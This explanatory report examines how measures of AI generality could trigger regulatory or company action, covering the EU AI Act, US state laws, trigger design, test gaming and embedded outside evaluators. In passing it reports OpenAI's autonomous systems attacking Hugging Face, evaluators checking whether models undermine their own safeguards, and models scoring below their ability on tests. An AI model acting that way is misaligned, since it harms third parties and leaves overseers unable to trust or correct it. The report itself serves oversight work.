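The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act's rules for models apply only to those that meet this definition, and all large language models on the market easily meet it. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission made the amount of computation used in training the main practical sign of generality, with a threshold of 10^23 arithmetic operations.

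The EU AI Act places stricter duties on models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

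Computing power only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the stricter group. The Commission can also place a model there based on its capabilities, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including how many tasks the model can do without additional training and its "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". These criteria resemble performance in held-out domains and sample efficiency, two signals that researchers already try to measure. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators through a delegated act, a secondary rule that doesn't require a new law but that the European Parliament or member states can block.

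This is the clearest way a generality signal could enter existing law. It would mainly extend the stricter duties to smaller models, such as one trained with 5 × 10^24 operations whose skills turned out to spread unusually well. The most capable models are far above 10^25 operations, so they already have those duties, and the Act has no higher level. For them, the signal could matter in the risk assessments that developers must already give the Commission, but it would not trigger any fixed action.

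### American states and Congress

California's SB 53 defines the models it covers partly as those "designed for generality of output" and sets a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The count includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so a developer that moves its spending from pretraining to RL is still covered. The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The catastrophic risks the law addresses are a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

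New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and members of Congress have put forward three proposals. Their status in early December 2026 was as follows, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

| Measure | Status | What it does or would do |
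|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
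| FRONTIER Act (Congress) | Proposed by Representative Lori Trahan | New federal regulator, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Congress) | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Congress) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, developer liability, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

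The state laws could cover a sign of general capability only if a company volunteered one. California lets large developers set their own thresholds but can fine them up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks. If a developer's framework promised to bring in an outside evaluator once its models began improving faster in several fields they weren't trained on, California could enforce that promise. No official can require a company to include such a clause, and companies can keep their broader promises in a separate document. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it handles SB 53 through other compliance frameworks, so California may not be able to enforce the research threshold Anthropic met in November.

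All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to evaluate models and block dangerous ones. If the final law defined its task broadly enough, the regulator could also evaluate models in fields they were not trained in. The SAFE AI draft goes furthest because its limits on capability growth would apply to general progress, without requiring proof of danger in a particular field first. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has also called for legislation with a "speed limit" to prevent full self-improvement by AI.

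Enforcing a limit on the speed of AI development requires measuring that speed, and METR's estimates for a single company ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the analysis. Most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would begin 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would apply only from the middle of 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can outperform the best human researchers to arrive before then.

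## How could such a signal be made into a trigger for action?

A company or government could turn a signal of spreading skill into a trigger by deciding beforehand what to measure, which result would require action and what that action would be. A single signal would probably give more false alarms than true ones, so a sensible trigger would combine several and start with steps that need few resources. The harder problem is that some responses take longer than the warning period is likely to last.

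*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) explains the appeal of fixing the terms of an if-then commitment early. Governments mostly prepare by predicting which threats are likely and acting on the prediction. An if-then commitment doesn't require anyone to predict when a threat will arrive.

### What to settle in advance

A usable trigger fixes seven things:

- The measurement, including its formula. As with the Transferability Index, the same scores can pass under one formula and fail under another.
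- The threshold, and what to do about a result very close to it.
- Who measures, since the developer has an interest in the answer.
- How often they measure.
- The action that follows.
- The deadline for starting it.
- The way back, meaning the result that ends the action. Without one, a company would have good reason to fight every alarm, since a false one could cost it money indefinitely.

People will want to change these terms later, sometimes for good reasons. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) proposes registering thresholds in advance and requiring a written justification for any later change. Under those rules, Anthropic could still have reworded its research threshold as it learned more, but an outside body could also require that new wording apply only from the next round of tests.

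### An example with three tests

The trigger below uses three of the signals that researchers already know how to measure. All its thresholds are illustrative.

| Signal | Measurement | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer ratio | Average gain on secret tests in 20 untrained fields, divided by the average gain on trained tasks, for one model just before and just after RL | At least 0.3, with a gain of 10 points or more on trained tasks and no field supplying over a fifth of the untrained gain |
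| Expert judgement | Share of 740 blind comparisons in which experts prefer the model's work to a professional's | 10 points above the best model of a year earlier |
| Learning within a session | Final score in a run of ten attempts at an unfamiliar task, minus the final score in a run of two | At least half the improvement of human beginners, on six of ten tasks |

Suppose RL raises a model's average on trained tasks from 50 to 70 and its average across the 20 untrained fields from 40 to 47. The ratio is 7/20, or 0.35, which is above the threshold. But if one field accounted for 60 of the 140 points gained across the untrained fields, the other nineteen gained only 4.2 points each on average. Their ratio is 0.21, so the testers would record no signal.

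An outside body would run the tests every six months, and again whenever a developer finished an unusually large RL run. It would report within six weeks, and the developer would have two weeks to act. The action would end after two rounds in a row below the threshold, or sooner if the testers found that the developer had trained on the fields that improved.

The terms must also cover near misses, such as METR's figure of 1.97 against Anthropic's threshold of two. If the threshold falls within the margin of error, the testers could repeat the test with new tasks within a month while the cheapest step goes ahead.

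### How often would the alarm be wrong?

Suppose the chance of a jump in generality during the next half-year is 10 percent. A signal appears in 70 percent of the half-years that lead to a jump and in 15 percent of those that don't. In 1,000 such half-years, 100 would lead to a jump, and 70 of these would show the signal. Another 135 of the remaining 900 would show it too. The chance of a jump, given a signal, is therefore

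(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 0.07 / 0.205 ≈ 34 percent

About two in three alarms would be false, even though the test is fairly good, because half-years without a jump are much more common than half-years with one.

A second signal with the same error rates helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first's. It would appear in 49 of the 70 true cases and about 20 of the 135 false ones, which raises the chance of a jump from 34 percent to about 71 percent. If the second signal only repeats the first, it appears in all 205 cases and the chance stays at 34 percent. Real signals would fall somewhere in between. If the second gave a false alarm in half the cases where the first had, the chance would rise only to 42 percent.

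Undisclosed training could easily cause such shared errors. If a developer quietly bought thousands of legal tasks and trained a model on them, the experts who judge legal work would rate the model higher, and its transfer ratio would also rise if law were among the secret fields. The two tests should therefore cover different fields. Better pretraining should affect the ratio less, but it could raise the other two scores together.

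A flat result is also evidence, and it lowers the chance of a jump. If all three tests in the example had these error rates and were independent, two signals and one flat result would put that chance at 46 percent, well below 71 percent. One signal and two flat results would put it at 6 percent, below the starting 10 percent.

These percentages look more precise than they are, because history offers very few cases from which to estimate the rates. If a signal had appeared before two of three past jumps, its true hit rate could lie anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent (a 95 percent interval). People also choose past cases in hindsight, and a rate from the GPT-3 era may not hold for models trained mostly by RL. The result is sensitive to all this:

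| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a jump after one signal | After two independent signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 16% | 24% |
| 70% | 15% | 34% | 71% |
| 90% | 5% | 67% | 97% |

The starting 10 percent is also a guess. One signal at the middle rates would raise a starting estimate of 3 percent to 13 percent, and one of 30 percent to 67 percent.

Testers could improve their estimate of the false-alarm rate before relying on it by running all three tests on older models with public weights, which nobody thinks were about to become broadly capable, and counting how often a signal appeared. Their estimate of the hit rate would remain mostly guesswork until there had been more jumps in general capability.

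### Is there time to respond?

The warning has to arrive early enough to cover the wait for the next test, the test itself and the response:

lead time needed = interval between tests + time to test + time to respond

Recent work gives a fair idea of the last two. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR studied a one-month window and published the report about 13 weeks after it opened. For laws, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) gives the dates when the duties in the EU's AI Act began to apply.

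| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Stress-test a company's system for monitoring its AI agents | METR at Anthropic, and later at OpenAI | 3 weeks |
| Assess the pace of research at one company | METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks, and a week more to publish |
| Assess one type of risk at four companies | METR, early 2026 | About 13 weeks |
| Get from a promise of outside access to the first day of work | OpenAI and the evaluator Transluce | About 12 weeks |
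| Improve security and alignment before training the next model | Anthropic, from November 2026 | At least 6 weeks |
| Bring a new law into effect | SAFE AI draft in Congress | 18 months after passage, for most measures |
| Agree and apply rules for general-purpose models | EU AI Act, from its proposal in April 2021 to August 2025 | Over 4 years |

A developer that runs tests every six months, takes three months to complete them and then needs six weeks for security work would need 10.5 months of warning in the worst case. If the response were instead a law that took 18 months to apply, that would rise to 27 months. The olympiad medals of 2025 came about 15 months before models solved open problems in large numbers, which would have left time for the security work but not for the law. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to nearly full marks in under six months, which would have been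 too fast for either response.

Lead times also shrink when progress speeds up. If AI develops twice as fast, a signal that used to come 15 months ahead comes only 7.5 months ahead. Testers can save time by measuring every three months and agreeing on access beforehand. If they also finished within six weeks, the worst case for the security work would fall from 10.5 months to six. Legislators can't work that fast, so they would have to grant a regulator the powers in advance, and the signal would determine only when the regulator uses them.

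Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of a model's final version shortly before release come too late for dangers that arise while a company is already using the model internally. A transfer ratio is computed from versions saved during training, so testers could have it months before release.

### Matching the step to the evidence

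A step is worth taking if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. If *P* is the chance of a jump, *B* the harm the step would avoid if a jump came and *C* its cost, that means

*P* > *C* / *B*

Suppose extra testing costs $2 million and would avoid $50 million of harm if there is a jump in capability. It is worth doing whenever the chance of a jump is above 4 percent. If delaying a release costs $1 billion and would avoid $2 billion of harm, the chance has to be above 50 percent. Nobody can estimate the harm well, but this comparison is a reason to take the cheap steps first. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly recommends that a government-run project set the threshold for reporting a capability lower than the one for unacceptable risk, and keep it very cautious while the science is immature.

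The three-test example could then work as follows. The probabilities assume the middle error rates, independent tests and a 10 percent starting chance.

| Signals | Share of half-years | Chance of a jump | Illustrative response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 0.5% | Next routine test in six months |
| One | 31% | 6% | Repeat the test, check the fields that improved for dangerous skills, and report privately to a regulator |
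| Two | 10% | 46% | Bring in more outside evaluators, tighten the security of the weights, and limit what the model may do inside the company without approval |
| Three | 4% | 92% | Postpone general release and the next large RL run until an outside review, for 90 days at a time |

A developer would take the least demanding step in nearly a third of all six-month periods, usually because of a false alarm, so it has to be one that people will keep taking. Reserving every serious step for when all three signals appear would also be a mistake, because only 34 percent of jumps would set off all three, while 78 percent would set off at least two.

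The first response is to look for dangers, because a rise in generality doesn't identify any by itself. For example, if a model trained on code has become better at chemistry, its developer should test whether the model has also become better at chemical weapons tasks, which the developer might not otherwise have tested.

Other companies may also need to know, since they use similar methods and could be close behind. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that companies' existing triggers are internal and separate for each type of danger. In a crisis, the companies might be discussing a joint response for the first time. A private report to a regulator could at least start that discussion earlier.

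### Could a company get round the test?

Companies train for tests that matter to them, so they would train for a test that could delay a release. Keeping the tasks secret helps, but a developer sees every question it runs on its own computers, so testers also need to replace tasks regularly. They could replace the oldest third each round, which would let them use each task three times and compare scores between rounds on the other two thirds. If scores rose much more on the old tasks than on new ones of equal difficulty, the old ones had probably leaked.

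The testers must be able to keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how the organisation sorts information into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. METR also reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a collection of secret tests that could delay a billion-dollar product would be a more attractive target.

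A secret test still can't measure transfer if nobody outside the developer knows what the model's RL training covered. A confidential register of RL environments would solve much of this problem. The developer would record each environment's field, number of tasks, kind of grader and number of attempts. Testers would receive the register before choosing their 20 fields, so they could pick ones that don't appear in it.

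Inspectors could check the register by reading a random sample of training records. If 5 percent of the records came from unregistered environments, a sample of 100 would have a 99.4 percent chance (1 − 0.95^100) of including at least one. If only 1 percent did, the chance would be 63 percent, and they would need about 300 records to raise it to 95 percent.

Companies already show outsiders this kind of material. Anthropic let METR see its training compute by domain. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announces access for four outside organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from that announcement that lists model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data. A register would take extra work to compile, but little in it would be more sensitive than this material.

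Models may score below their actual ability on a test, so testers should compare the results with how the models perform in ordinary use.

Even honest testing is of little use if the company can redact the findings, as Anthropic did with most of METR's key evidence. For a trigger, the public only needs to know the three scores and whether each crossed its threshold. The company could agree before the test to let the testers publish these, while a regulator gets the unredacted report. The company could still protect its methods, but it couldn't hide that it was now required to act as it had promised.

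### Evaluators inside the companies

Some of the people who could run such a test have worked inside the two leading companies since the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to get "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. METR publishes its findings, but Anthropic can require some redactions.

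Amodei had promised this in September, citing the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

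Much of this criticism is fair, although METR had secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, which should help with staffing. Its record since then is also better than the critic expected. In November it publicly disagreed with Anthropic's description of its own acceleration, but it had no power to make Anthropic act on that disagreement. A trigger can work with evaluators like these as long as somebody else, preferably a regulator, enforces the action.

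OpenAI's programme is more limited. Chief executive Sam Altman also promised "employee-like" access in September, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of Apollo's people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the safeguards on themselves or their successors. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

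METR's task comes closest to measuring transfer. Mowshowitz quotes terms under which METR will examine OpenAI's largest RL run to date, with access to versions of the model saved during the run and records of its training attempts. An evaluator could run secret tests on those saved versions and calculate a transfer ratio. But METR has agreed to study misbehaviour, and none of the four organisations has announced plans to study how widely skills spread.

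The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* would be a serious problem for a public trigger. Transluce, a nonprofit, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides any requests for more access. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. An early signal would appear first in such models, but Transluce can't publish results about them. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on a warning, but outsiders wouldn't know whether the committee had received one.

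Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

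Both programmes are voluntary and new, but they remove one practical objection to a transfer trigger, that no company would give outsiders access to the necessary data.

### The case against relying on triggers

Someone who doubts that generality can be measured reliably could act on specific dangers instead. A model that can break into a well-defended network is dangerous whether it learned this from training on cyberattacks or as a side effect of learning to code. Companies already work this way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they couldn't rule out the models having crossed a danger threshold.

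The approach has two weaknesses. First, experts haven't agreed on where to set the threshold, even for a single field. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found no universally accepted set. Second, developers test only for dangers that someone has thought of. They could use a generality signal to decide when to look for others, so the signal is better used alongside danger tests than in place of them.

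Thresholds for computing power, like those in the EU's AI Act, are much simpler. A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, so a regulator gets a warning earlier than any test could provide. But two models trained with the same amount of computing power can differ greatly in how far their skills spread beyond the tasks they were trained on. METR is confident that growth in computing power doesn't explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, so a rule based on computing power alone would have missed it.

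Continuous supervision avoids thresholds. Evaluators who work inside a company for years could notice a worrying change that nobody had thought to define, and they wouldn't have to argue about whether 1.97 is close enough to two. But no result would oblige anyone to act, and when a delay would cost a billion dollars, a company can find reasons to keep watching instead. Bank supervisors have legal powers to act on what they see, which METR and the other evaluators lack.

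Another objection is that governments put too much effort into detecting the shift to general capability and too little into preparing for it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so holding back one company's model would give limited protection. They also think people and organisations will change more slowly than AI improves, which would leave more time to adapt than a measure of capability suggests.

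*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) applies the idea to American infrastructure and finds that companies are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. A water company that can still run its pumps by hand is safer whether an attacker's AI gained its skills through transfer or direct training, and even if the warning comes too late or never comes.

This is a strong argument for paying for resilience now rather than waiting for a signal, because preparing thousands of water companies and hospitals takes years. It is a weaker argument against having triggers, because that preparation doesn't help a developer decide whether to release a model next month. Kapoor and colleagues also want early warnings, and their planned repeats of the open-ended research tests could supply the expert-judged part of a trigger if the graders and the difficulty stayed the same.
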